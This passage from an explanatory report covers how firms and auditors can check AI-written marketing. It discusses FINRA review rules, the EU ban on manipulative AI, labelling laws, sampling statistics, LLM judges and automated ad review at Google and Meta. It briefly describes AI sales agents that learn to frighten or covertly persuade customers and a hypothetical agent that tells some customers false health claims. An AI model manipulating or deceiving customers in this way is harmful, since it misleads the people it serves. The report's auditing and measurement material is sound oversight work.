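| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days | The firm may review it afterwards, based on risk |
| Institutional communication | Only institutional investors | The firm sets procedures, which may allow later review |

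The main exceptions to prior approval by a principal (a supervisor registered with FINRA) are posts in interactive online forums and messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. Firms may supervise both as they do correspondence.

Judged only by the number of recipients, a message written for one person is correspondence, so nobody has to read it before it goes out. FINRA confirmed in guidance of May 2024 that chatbot messages can fall into any of the three types, depending on their nature and the number of recipients, and that firms are responsible for AI-written messages just as they are for human ones. But it is unclear how to count recipients when software writes many versions of one message. If a broker's AI emails 40,000 customers to recommend the same fund, wording each email a little differently, each email is correspondence on its own,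 but together they look like one retail communication that a principal should have approved. Rule 2210 sets no threshold for how much two versions must differ to count as separate communications, so a firm might avoid prior approval by personalising more.

A firm that reviews messages later needs written procedures suited to its business, staff training, and surveillance to check that people follow the procedures. A principal can delegate the reading but remains responsible for it. The record must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action taken on significant problems. The rule also states, "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." Supervisors generally may not supervise their own work or report to the people they supervise, a principle that would also count against letting the AI that wrote a message be its only reviewer. Neither rule prescribes a sample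 size, but a firm has to justify the one it chooses. A false claim in an email outside the sample still breaks the content standards.

In July 2026, FINRA proposed in *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) to extend risk-based review to retail communications, so that each firm would decide which categories need a principal's approval before use. FINRA gave the speed and volume of AI-generated messages as one reason. Firms would have to consider factors including the complexity of the product, the qualifications of whoever prepared the message, and whether the message appears tailored to a specific audience or individual. Tailoring can exempt a message from prior approval under the present rule, but under the proposal firms would weigh it when deciding whether the message needs that approval. Comments closed on 11 September, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have to approve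 any change. The SEC has already approved a separate amendment to Rule 2210, on forecasts of investment performance (Almazora, 2026, *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*).

The notice also contains a rare measurement of how well human approval works. Firms must file certain retail communications with FINRA, and a qualified principal must approve each one first. Between 2023 and 2025, FINRA's staff reviewed 172,898 communications that firms filed after first use, and found that 10%, or roughly 17,000, did not comply with its standards despite that approval. The filings were not a random sample of brokers' marketing, and a violation could be a missing disclosure as well as a false claim. Even so, an AI-run campaign should not be judged against a human reviewer who catches every violation.

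Firms filed 4,501 communications before first use, and 24% failed. New firms, which have to file early, submitted 1,295 of them, and 69% of those failed, accounting for about four-fifths of the group's failures. The 24% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that early filing makes ads worse.

FINRA staff took an average of 15 business days in 2025 to review an ad filed after first use, down from 38 in 2023. Firms may wait up to ten business days after an ad's first use to file it. A misleading ad could therefore run for five weeks before FINRA objected, and by then an AI-run campaign could have replaced it many times.

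In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA asks firms that use generative AI to keep records that make later review possible. It recommends logging prompts and outputs, tracking which model version the firm used and when, and having people check regularly for errors and bias, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In the same report, FINRA warns about AI agents that act without human sign-off, exceed their intended authority or are hard to audit (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*). In its newest oversight report, for 2027, FINRA again asks brokers to tighten their AI controls (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*).

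The precedent has limits outside finance because brokers have registered supervisors, compulsory records and a regulator that can demand any message for a spot check. A toothbrush company has none of these. It can still review a reasonable selection of its messages, but no rule makes this sufficient, and regulators haven't promised to accept it.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

An accurate message can still be illegal in the EU if an AI system uses it to manipulate someone. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A similar ban covers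 systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban applies to companies that supply such systems and to companies that use them. It covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective. According to the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or rewards without its makers intending this. An AI sales agent that learned to frighten customers could therefore fall under the ban even if nobody requested that tactic.

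Significant harm is the harder test for most marketing to meet. The covertly persuasive chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' study would be unlikely to meet it, because the books were cheap. An agent that used the same tactics to sell high-interest loans to people already in debt would be much more likely to meet it, and might also be exploiting their economic situation. According to the act's preamble, common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. An ordinary persuasive ad is therefore safe, but an auditor can't settle a doubtful case from the wording alone. They would also need to know who received the message, what those people then did and what harm resulted.

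### What an AI label tells an auditor

Labelling laws cover only whether AI made what the viewer sees. New York's law on synthetic performers has applied since 9 June 2026, and Article 50 of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026, according to *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026). China and India also require labels on some ads.

New York requires whoever produces or creates an ad to disclose conspicuously any synthetic performer in it. A synthetic performer is a digitally created figure that looks like a real human performer but isn't a recognisable person. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The duty applies only if the advertiser has "actual knowledge" of the synthetic performer. Whether anyone looked at the ad therefore matters under this law, because a firm that never sees its finished ads may not know that its software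 has put a synthetic performer in one.

Article 50 sets different duties for different material. People who deal with a chat agent must be told that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake (a realistic but false image, recording or video of people, objects, places or events) must disclose that it is artificial. AI-written text needs a disclosure only if it aims to inform the public on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The toothbrush company's headline therefore needs no label. A political party's AI-written text about tax policy might need one because nobody read it, in addition to meeting the EU's separate rules on political advertising.

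The party that must label an ad may not be the one legally responsible for its claims. IAB Austria, an advertising trade body, found in a guide that the agency must usually do the labelling under EU rules, according to *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026). That makes sense when the agency operates the AI tool, but it is less clear who must label the ad when a platform's tool alters an image by default, as happened to REI.

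Labeling an AI-generated ad takes several steps. The tool that makes the image may embed an invisible mark, the advertiser declares whether it used AI, and the platform looks for marks or runs its own detector, then shows a notice. Any of these steps can fail. For example, software can strip the mark, or an advertiser can tick the wrong box. Labels can also appear by mistake. In 2024 Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared on real photographs that people had only retouched, and Meta renamed it "AI info" after photographers complained.

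Labels help auditors find material to check because a label means that someone declared or detected AI in the ad. A label does not show whether the ad's claim is true, whether a person reviewed the ad, or why the system chose its recipients. An ad may lack a label because AI played no part, because the law did not require one, or because someone failed to add it.

A count by Resemble AI, which sells software for detecting synthetic media, suggests that few advertisers mention AI in their ad text. The company collected 37,768 image and video files from Facebook and Instagram ads in September 2026. Its detector flagged 3,379 (8.9%) as AI-generated or manipulated, and only two of those had ad text that mentioned AI. Rijo notes that the company has a commercial interest in the result, and the last page of Resemble AI's report advertises its detectors.

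The figure depends on the detector's error rate. If the detector wrongly flagged 2% of genuine files, about 700 of the 3,379 flags would be false. The count also covers only the text of the ads, so an ad could display Meta's "AI info" label and still be counted as lacking a disclosure. Not all the flagged files were subject to a labelling law. Fewer than half of those that Resemble AI examined for content showed a person, and it couldn't determine where most of the ads had run. To count violations, an auditor would have to establish where each ad appeared, what it showed and, in New York, what the advertiser knew.

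## How many messages must an auditor sample?

Neither FINRA's rules nor general advertising law sets a sample size, so an auditor has to base it on the rarest fault the audit needs to find. A few thousand random messages are enough to measure a common fault, however large the campaign, but far too few for a fault that affects one message in 100,000 or only a small group of customers.

### What a clean sample rules out

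Suppose the toothbrush company sends one message to each of 10 million people. An auditor reads 3,000 of the messages, chosen at random, and finds no violations. If a share *p* of the messages breaks the rule, the chance that one random message is acceptable is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* messages in the sample are acceptable is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants the highest *p* that would produce a clean sample 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

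By the rule of three, an auditor who reads *n* messages and finds no violations can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below 3/*n*, provided *n* is above about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might wrongly conclude that it never happens.

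| Messages read, all acceptable | Upper limit on the rate | Possible violations in 10 million | Reading time at 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | Under 2 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 17 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 167 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 | 1,667 hours |

A campaign can therefore contain about 10,000 violations even if a sample of 3,000 messages is clean. The last row also gives the sample needed to catch a very rare fault. If one message in 100,000 promises that the brush removes all plaque, an auditor must read about 300,000 messages to have a 95% chance of finding one, which would take one person most of a working year.

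The size of the campaign barely affects the upper limit on the rate of bad messages. If an auditor reads 3,000 messages and finds no problems, the limit is 0.1% whether the company sent 10 million messages or a billion. In a campaign of a billion messages, that limit allows up to a million bad ones.

Platforms face the same problem. Meta's *Prevalence* explains how the company samples views of posts on Facebook and Instagram to estimate how often violating content is viewed. When violations are too rare to estimate this way, Meta publishes only an upper limit, for example 0.04% for terrorist propaganda. Under the rule of three, setting that limit would take a sample of about 7,500 with no violations.

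The rule holds only if the sample is random and the reader recognises every violation. If a reader finds no violations in 3,000 messages but would recognise only 80% of them, the upper limit on the violation rate rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. Careful reviewers do miss defects. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people independently review the same 80 conversations with a chat agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In seven of their eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect.

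### Measuring a rate and detecting drift

If the sample does contain violations, the auditor can estimate how common they are. Thirty violations in 3,000 messages give an estimated rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 1.4%. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many messages, because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

Detecting drift takes more reading because the earlier and later measurements both contain random error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 2,300 messages from each period. Detecting a rise as small as the one El and Zou found in Llama's sales pitches, from 2.28% to 2.60%, takes about 36,500 messages from each period, or about 200 hours of reading for each.

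An auditor who spreads the reading over time learns less about any one week. If the auditor reads 750 messages a week for four weeks and finds no violations, the upper limit on the average violation rate is 0.1% for the month but 0.4% for the last week alone. This difference matters when the system may have rewritten every message the previous weekend.

### Harm that falls on a few people

A low overall violation rate can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose the toothbrush company's chat agent tells 2,000 customers with bleeding gums that the brush cures gum disease, and sends accurate messages to everyone else. The violation rate is 2,000 in 10 million, or 0.02%. A random sample of 3,000 would contain 0.6 of these messages on average, and the chance of it containing none is (1 − 0.0002)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 55%. An auditor who did find one might dismiss it as a stray error, even though every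 customer in that group received the false claim.

Real advertising shows a milder form of this concentration. In *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) recorded the ads that 132 Americans saw on their computers over three months each, in 2021 and 2022. 36 people received 80% of the impressions of deceptive ads, while 60 people received the same share for ordinary product ads. Ordinary ads provide a baseline because heavy Facebook users see more ads of every kind. Some participants saw problematic ads, a broader category that includes clickbait, more than three times as often as the median participant.

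Personalisation can strengthen the pattern. According to internal Meta documents that Reuters reviewed, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because the system is designed to match ads to their interests. A Meta spokesman said the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach to fraud.

An auditor who suspects that harm is concentrated can use stratified sampling, dividing the messages into groups and drawing a separate random sample from each. Suppose 50,000 customers have mentioned gum trouble to the chat agent, including all 2,000 who received the false claim. A simple random sample of 3,000 would contain only about 15 messages to this group. The auditor instead draws 1,000 from the group and 2,000 from everyone else. Since 4% of the group received the false claim, the auditor should find about 40 examples. Reading just 75 messages from the group would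 have given a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Pooling the two samples would give 40 violations in 3,000 messages, or 1.3%. This is 67 times too high because the auditor deliberately oversampled the riskier group. The correct estimate multiplies each group's violation rate by its share of all messages and adds the results: 0.5% × 4% + 99.5% × 0% = 0.02%.

Reading more messages from one group leaves fewer readings for the others. With 2,000 clean readings from everyone else, the upper limit for those customers is 0.15%, compared with 0.1% for a clean sample of 3,000. Stratifying also helps only if the auditor divides the messages in a way that separates the harmful ones from the rest. Dividing the customers by country would have left the false claim about as hard to find as before.

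Meta stratifies some of its measurements, sampling more heavily where violations are more likely. Its published prevalence figures exclude private conversations on Messenger and Instagram, so they don't cover what businesses' chat agents write there.

The same technique can measure an automated review's recall. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes stratified sampling because estimating recall from a simple random sample could place a disproportionate burden on companies. (The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online platforms.) In the earlier example of 100,000 messages, the review flagged 2,780, of which 800 broke the rule, and missed 200 violations among the other 97,220. An auditor who didn't know how many were missed could read all the flagged messages and a random 3,000 of the rest. The random sample would contain about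 six violations, from which the auditor would estimate that the review missed 194 and had a recall of 80%. Because that estimate relies on only six violations, the 95% interval for recall is wide, from about 65% to 92%.

### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest, an image-sharing service, extends this idea from groups to individual items. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, which has run every day for over a year. The system measures content on the platform rather than one advertiser's campaign, but an advertiser could apply the method to any log that lists its messages and their impressions.

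The system starts with every item that received at least one impression that day. It measures prevalence by impressions, so a violating image with 50,000 impressions counts 50,000 times as much as one with a single impression.

Next, the system gives each item a weight equal to its impressions multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. It adds a tiny constant to the score so that even harmless-looking items can be selected. An item's chance on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. An LLM judge then labels the sampled items against a written policy that specialists have reviewed. The risk score affects which items are sampled but is never used as a label.

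The resulting sample contains far too many risky items to be representative. To correct for this, the system divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection:

estimated prevalence = sum of (impressions × label ÷ chance of selection) ÷ sum of (impressions ÷ chance of selection)

The label is 1 for a violation and 0 for an acceptable item. The chance of selection is proportional to impressions times risk score, so the impressions cancel out and, ignoring the tiny constant, each sampled item counts in proportion to 1 divided by its risk score.

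In a hypothetical example, risky-looking items receive 2% of impressions, and a tenth of those impressions go to violations, so the true prevalence is 0.2%. The auditor samples 1,000 items.

| | Risky-looking items | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| Share of impressions | 2% | 98% |
| Risk score | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Items in the sample | 500 | 500 |
| Violations in the sample | 50 | 0 |
| Weight in the estimate (1 ÷ score) | 2.04 | 100 |

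Violations make up 5% of the raw sample. After reweighting, the estimate is (50 × 2.04) ÷ (500 × 2.04 + 500 × 100), or 0.2%, which is correct. A random sample of impressions would have contained about two violations instead of 50, making the estimate much less certain.

The large weights also make the estimate sensitive to single labels. If the judge labelled one of the other items as a violation, that item would count for 100 and the estimate would roughly double. Pinterest internally reports a 95% confidence interval with each estimate, based on how much the weighted results vary. It also tracks the effective sample size, which falls as the weights become more uneven. The effective sample size in this example would be about 520 out of 1,000.

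Dobi and colleagues tested how strongly the risk score should influence sampling, using a simulation with 10,000 readings a day. Sampling by impressions multiplied by the risk score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower than sampling by impressions alone. Using the fourth power of the score filled a fifth of the sample with violations, but made the interval 2.9 times wider than the ordinary score did, because a few low-scoring items dominated the result. When the researchers made the scores much less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the interval widened by 63%. An auditor can therefore use a mediocre risk score without biasing the result, but will need to read more messages to get the same precision.

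In production, using the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11. The table gives typical settings for three policy areas, which Pinterest does not name.

| Policy area | Gain in violations found | Labels per day | Smallest detectable weekly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 times | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 11.4 times | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10.8 times | 10,000 | 5.0% |

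The last column shows changes relative to the area's usual prevalence, so a 5% change could mean a rise from 1% to 1.05%. At twenty seconds each, the labels budgeted for area B would take about 70 people a full working day. Pinterest can afford that many labels because its LLM judge costs less than a tenth as much as human review.

Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't check them. But Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is a good reason not to rely on complaints in place of sampling.

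The system can break down one day's sample by country, content age or part of the site, but a small group of people may still have too few sampled items to measure. Dobi and colleagues leave measuring the share of users who saw at least one violation to future work. Even this share would not fully solve the problem of concentrated harm, because in the gum disease example it would be 0.02%, the same as the prevalence. An auditor would still need to look at the affected group separately.

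### Errors in the labels

Sampling more messages does not correct errors in the labels. Dobi and colleagues give an example in which the true prevalence of violations is 0.1%, and the LLM judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Out of a million impressions, 1,000 break the rule, and the judge catches 900 of them. It also wrongly flags 999 of the 999,000 acceptable ones. In total it flags 1,899 impressions, or 0.19%, nearly double the true figure.

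False positives cause most of the error because acceptable messages are so much more common than violations. A measured rate close to the true rate doesn't prove that the judge is good. A worse judge, with a recall of 50%, would produce a more accurate total of 0.15%, because the violations it missed would offset more of its false positives.

If the auditor knows both error rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests removes the bias:

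true prevalence = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

In the example, (0.1899% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) gives a corrected rate of 0.1%. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the formula when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the judge's bias could be mistaken for a real trend. In this example, the false positive rate is more than half the measured rate.

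In practice, the auditor has to estimate the judge's error rates by comparing its labels with human ones, and small errors in those estimates can distort the result. Suppose human reviewers label 1,000 messages acceptable. The judge should wrongly flag about one of them, but by chance it might flag two. The auditor would then estimate the false positive rate at 0.2%, and the corrected prevalence would be negative. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. The paper also suggests starting with about ten human-labelled examples of each kind, acceptable and unacceptable, then using the results to decide which kind needs more.

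When violations are rare, human reviewers have to spend most of their effort checking acceptable messages. Measuring the judge's false positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points takes about 96,000 acceptable messages. Someone who read 96,000 random messages could instead estimate the prevalence of violations directly, with about the same precision and without a judge.

Checking the flags is often less work. One person could read all 1,899 flagged messages in about 11 hours and remove the false flags, leaving only the missed violations to estimate. Alternatively, the auditor can take the violation rate in a random, human-labelled sample and use the judge to adjust it. If the judge flags a larger share of that sample than of the whole campaign, the sample probably contains too many violations, so the auditor lowers the estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*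 (2026) found this kind of method more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen formula. With the judge in this example, it would reduce the human reading needed for a given precision by roughly two-fifths.

A judge's error rates can also change with the material. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scored judges by recall minus false positive rate, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. One judge scored 0.38 when marking one AI model's biology answers and only 0.09 when marking another's. Using the same error rates for both models could make the less accurate one appear better. An auditor who measured a judge on spring headlines and reused the figures for autumn chat messages could likewise see drift where there was none or miss real drift.

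No correction works if the review flags nothing. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people confirmed 23 defects across 100 conversations, but the automated pass/fail check flagged none of the conversations. When the measured rate is zero, the correction formula can only return zero or a negative number. To learn anything about the true rate, the auditor needs people to read some of the messages.

These errors will matter more as companies replace human labellers with AI. Meta wrote in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was beginning to use AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect the change. If the new labels have a different false positive rate, the published figures for rare violations could move sharply while people see the same content as before. Having both humans and AI label the same sample would show how much of a change came from the new labels.

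### When every message is different

Pinterest can learn about thousands of impressions by labelling one popular image, and an advertiser with 100 variants can read them all. But if each customer receives a unique message, reading a message checks only one impression. The rule of three still holds, and the auditor can still sample by risk score.

Grouping similar messages recovers some of the advantage. Google clusters similar ads in its own review process, and Amazon uses samples for human checks. An auditor can group messages in several ways:

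- By template, where the system fills gaps in a fixed text. One reading can reveal a fault in the fixed part, and a separate check of the inserted names, prices and offers can cover much of the rest.
- By claim, so that "twice as much plaque" and "double the plaque removal" fall into the same group. The auditor can then compare each claim with the evidence for it.
- By recipient type, using what the system knew or inferred about the person. This can reveal that customers with gum trouble receive different promises from everyone else.

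The auditor then samples within each group, reading more from new or risky groups, and weights the results by each group's share of impressions. To put an upper limit of 1% on a group's violation rate, the auditor must read 300 messages and find no violations, so 200 groups take 60,000 readings. With so many groups, some will also appear clean by chance. If the true rate were exactly 1% in all 200, about ten would still produce a clean sample of 300. Dividing a campaign by 20 claims, 10 recipient types and 5 languages creates 1,000 groups, which take 300,000 readings.

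Grouping works badly when a small difference in wording has a large effect. The toothbrush headlines with and without "as a manual brush" are nearly identical, so software that groups text by similarity would probably put them together. If 1% of the group lacked those words, an auditor who read ten examples would have about a 90% chance of seeing only accurate ones.

The same problem affects chat agents when auditors group customers' questions by meaning. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models they were testing. Some rewordings changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording.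 The study tested small open models on requests they should refuse, and the risk may vary less with the wording of shopping questions. Still, testing only one typical question from each group is a poor way to audit a chat agent.

Grouping by recipient also requires the auditor to know which traits matter. If the system has learned to make stronger promises to people who write to it late at night, grouping by age and country will hide the pattern. A simple random sample from the whole campaign, drawn alongside the grouped ones, gives some protection because it doesn't depend on the auditor's guesses. Messages that fit no group need their own sample.

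With chat agents, an auditor should sample whole conversations. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test conversations, a customer asked what was in the basket, mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A reviewer who saw only the agent's last reply could not tell whether the order contained dairy. But ten messages from one conversation provide less information about the campaign than ten from different conversations, because messages in the same conversation tend to share the same faults. If the correlation between faults within a conversation is 0.5, then 3,000 messages from 300 conversations provide about as much information as 545 independent messages. The auditor should count conversations rather than messages when applying the rule of three.

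### Forecasting faults too rare to sample

A sample with no bad messages gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, but an auditor who can question the chat agent directly can also measure how close it comes to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this by estimating the chance that each question in a test set will produce the unwanted behaviour, for example by collecting 100 answers to it. A question that produced an acceptable answer the first time may still occasionally produce a bad one.

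The method then uses the ten riskiest questions to predict how risky the worst question in a much larger set would be. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of questions that are at least as risky. For many kinds of data, the points at the risky end fall roughly on a straight line, which the researchers extend to rarer questions. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 produces a false health claim once in 10,000 answers, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 1,000 answers. Extending the line gives a prediction that the riskiest question in 100,000 will produce one about 2% of the time.

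In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the worst risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is useful for deciding whether an agent needs more work, but a forecast of 2% could still mean a true risk of 0.2% or 20%. Of all the worst-risk forecasts in this part of the study, 34% were too low, which is the more dangerous error.

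The method can require labeling a huge number of answers. Asking 1,000 questions 100 times each produces 100,000 answers, and even that many can miss very rare ones. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of their test requests when each was asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was asked 10,000 times.

They reduced the work using the same principle as Pinterest. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results to match the original. This method took 10 to 20 times fewer answers and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. But it requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An advertiser that rents a closed model or uses Meta's agent doesn't have the weights, so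 only the supplier could run this kind of test.

Jones and colleagues also assume that future questions will resemble the ones in the test, and did not study what happens when the questions differ. An AI-run campaign can break that assumption within days by reaching new customers or changing how its agent sells. The auditor would need to collect new questions and repeat the forecast after each change, and keep sampling real conversations in the meantime.

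## Can a second AI system review every message?

A second AI system can read every message in a campaign before it goes out, at a small fraction of the cost of human review, but it will let many bad messages through. Amazon compared its automated review with human review on 150,000 AI-written ads. The automated review missed more than half of the ads that the human reviewers had rejected, and the human reviewers had accepted most of the ads it rejected.

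### The usual chain of review

Firms usually put several checks in order of cost, so that the expensive ones handle only what the cheap ones can't settle.

The first checks are fixed rules that detect forbidden words, missing warnings and text that is too long. The toothbrush company could block "twice as much plaque" unless "as a manual brush" follows it. That rule would catch the shortened headline every time with very little computation, but it wouldn't stop "leaves no plaque behind". *Interactor* (2026) describes an ad-writing system whose text must pass checks by more than 100 rules and by AI models before release. These checks block, among other things, health ads that make unsupported claims about treatment.

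The next check uses small classifiers, programs that have each learned from labelled examples to score messages for one kind of violation. They recognise wording that no rule lists, but someone has to collect the examples and retrain them when the policy changes. An LLM judge, a large language model that labels or scores messages against written criteria, costs more to run but is easier to adapt, because its owner can change the policy by rewriting the instructions. It can also read the policy, the message and the product's data sheet together. People handle the cases that remain doubtful.

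*Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Luo, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain like this that Google built for ad images. Specialists, with help from an LLM, write short descriptions of what a policy forbids and of similar things it allows. Software measures how closely each new image matches each description. If the matches clearly favor one decision, the software makes it. An LLM reviews the unclear images, and a human expert reviews those on which the LLM has low confidence.

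A violation that an early stage clears never reaches the later ones. If the classifiers send 70% of violations to the judge and the judge catches 90% of those, the chain catches 63%, and even a perfect judge would raise that only to 70%. People also never see the messages that the judge misclassifies with high confidence.

Which stage makes the final decision also matters. Palma, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery*, tested an LLM agent that looks for hijacked advertising accounts at Meta. When the agent decided alone, it had 92% recall but only 25% precision. When it only gathered evidence, and rules and a statistical model made the decision, precision rose to 44.6% and recall fell to 66%. For every 100 hijacked accounts, the second version would raise about 82 false alarms instead of 276, but miss 34 accounts instead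 of 8. Wrongly locking a business out of its account does real damage, so the second version may suit Meta better. A firm that wrongly blocks a draft headline loses little, because its system can write another, so it can tolerate many more false alarms.

### How Google's review has changed

In 2024, running an LLM on every ad was too expensive even for Google. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra et al., 2024) describes how the company avoided doing so. The work covered 400 million ad images from a 30-day period and one policy, which restricts nudity and sexually suggestive content.

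The system first picked images that resembled known violations, came from accounts with earlier violations or scored highly with older models. It then removed duplicates and inactive images, grouped similar ones and chose representatives. The LLM reviewed about 400,000 images, roughly one in a thousand. Software copied each verdict to near-identical images and used the newly found violations to choose candidates for the next round.

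Copying the verdicts doubled the number of ads labelled as violations. The whole process labelled about twice as many images as an older model without an LLM, with higher precision. Qiao and colleagues describe this as doubling recall, but the comparison leaves out violations that both systems missed. They also report that the process helped remove more than 15% of the image ad impressions that broke this policy.

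Copying a verdict from one picture to near-identical ones works well for nudity, because if one picture contains it, the others nearly always do too. It would work badly for the toothbrush headlines, as would grouping by similarity. Choosing candidates that resemble known violations also makes new kinds of violation easier to miss.

Luo and colleagues' later system had a precision of 90.8% in a test on tobacco images. It found 63.4% of the violations that either it or an older model found, while the older model found 48.2%. Those shares add up to 111.6%, so the two systems had only 11.6% of these violations in common, and the new system caught about a quarter of what the older model found. If it caught the same share of the violations that the older model missed, its true recall would be about 24%. That is a rough guess, because the two systems may be good at different kinds of image, but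 the small overlap is a good reason to run both.

Google has since moved much of this work to Gemini, its family of LLMs. According to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*, the models also use the account's age, the advertiser's behaviour and patterns across campaigns. By the end of 2025, Google was reviewing most new Responsive Search Ads instantly on submission, and it planned to extend this to more formats in 2026.

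Google had already tried judging advertisers as a whole. In *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety*, Wallace, Dogra and colleagues (2024) gave an LLM a profile of each advertiser's ads, website and targeting. On a small test set, the LLM was 95% accurate at identifying advertisers who complied with the policy. Information about the advertiser helps expose scammers but is less useful for catching an honest company whose software has started to exaggerate. The toothbrush company, for example, would have an old account, a real address and a clean record.

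Instant review may also miss faults that appear only when Google assembles an ad. For a Responsive Search Ad, the advertiser supplies up to 15 headlines and 4 descriptions, and Google's system chooses a combination for each search, according to PPC Land. If each ad shows three headlines and two descriptions, a full set allows 32,760 arrangements. A reviewer might accept "Removes twice as much plaque" because another headline adds "Compared with a manual brush", but some people may see the first without the second. In its announcement, Google doesn't say whether the instant review covers the assembled ads.

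### What Google's 99% figure leaves out

In the same announcement, Google wrote that in 2025 its systems "caught over 99% of policy-violating ads before they ever served". Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* makes a more careful claim, that of the 8.3 billion ads Google blocked or removed, it stopped over 99% before anyone saw them. This percentage is based only on ads that Google caught, so an ad that broke the rules and ran without Google noticing can't lower it.

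The table shows how much this could matter. The numbers of undetected ads are invented.

| Violating ads Google never found | Google's reported figure | Share of all violating ads stopped before anyone saw them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1 billion | 99% | 88% |
| 8.3 billion | 99% | about 50% |

The figure can even improve when the review gets worse. If Google stopped looking for bad ads that were already running, it would find none, and the figure would rise to 100%.

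The percentage also counts ads, not impressions. The remaining share, just under 1%, could be up to 83 million ads that people saw before Google removed them, and a single one could have had millions of impressions. To estimate how often people see violating ads, Google would have to review a random sample of impressions, as Meta does for posts.

Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which EU law requires, covers January to June 2025. Except for Google Shopping, it leaves out action taken on ads before they appear, so outsiders can't use it to check the 99% figure.

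Google's other totals changed a good deal between 2024 and 2025, according to PPC Land.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ads blocked or removed | 5.1 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Ads restricted | 9.1 billion | 4.8 billion |
| Advertiser accounts suspended | 39.2 million | 24.9 million |

The 2025 totals include 602 million ads and 4 million accounts that Google linked to scams. Google also acted on more than four times as many user reports as the year before. These figures don't show whether people saw fewer bad ads. The number of blocked ads could have risen because detection improved, advertisers submitted more bad ads, or Google began blocking ads that it used to restrict.

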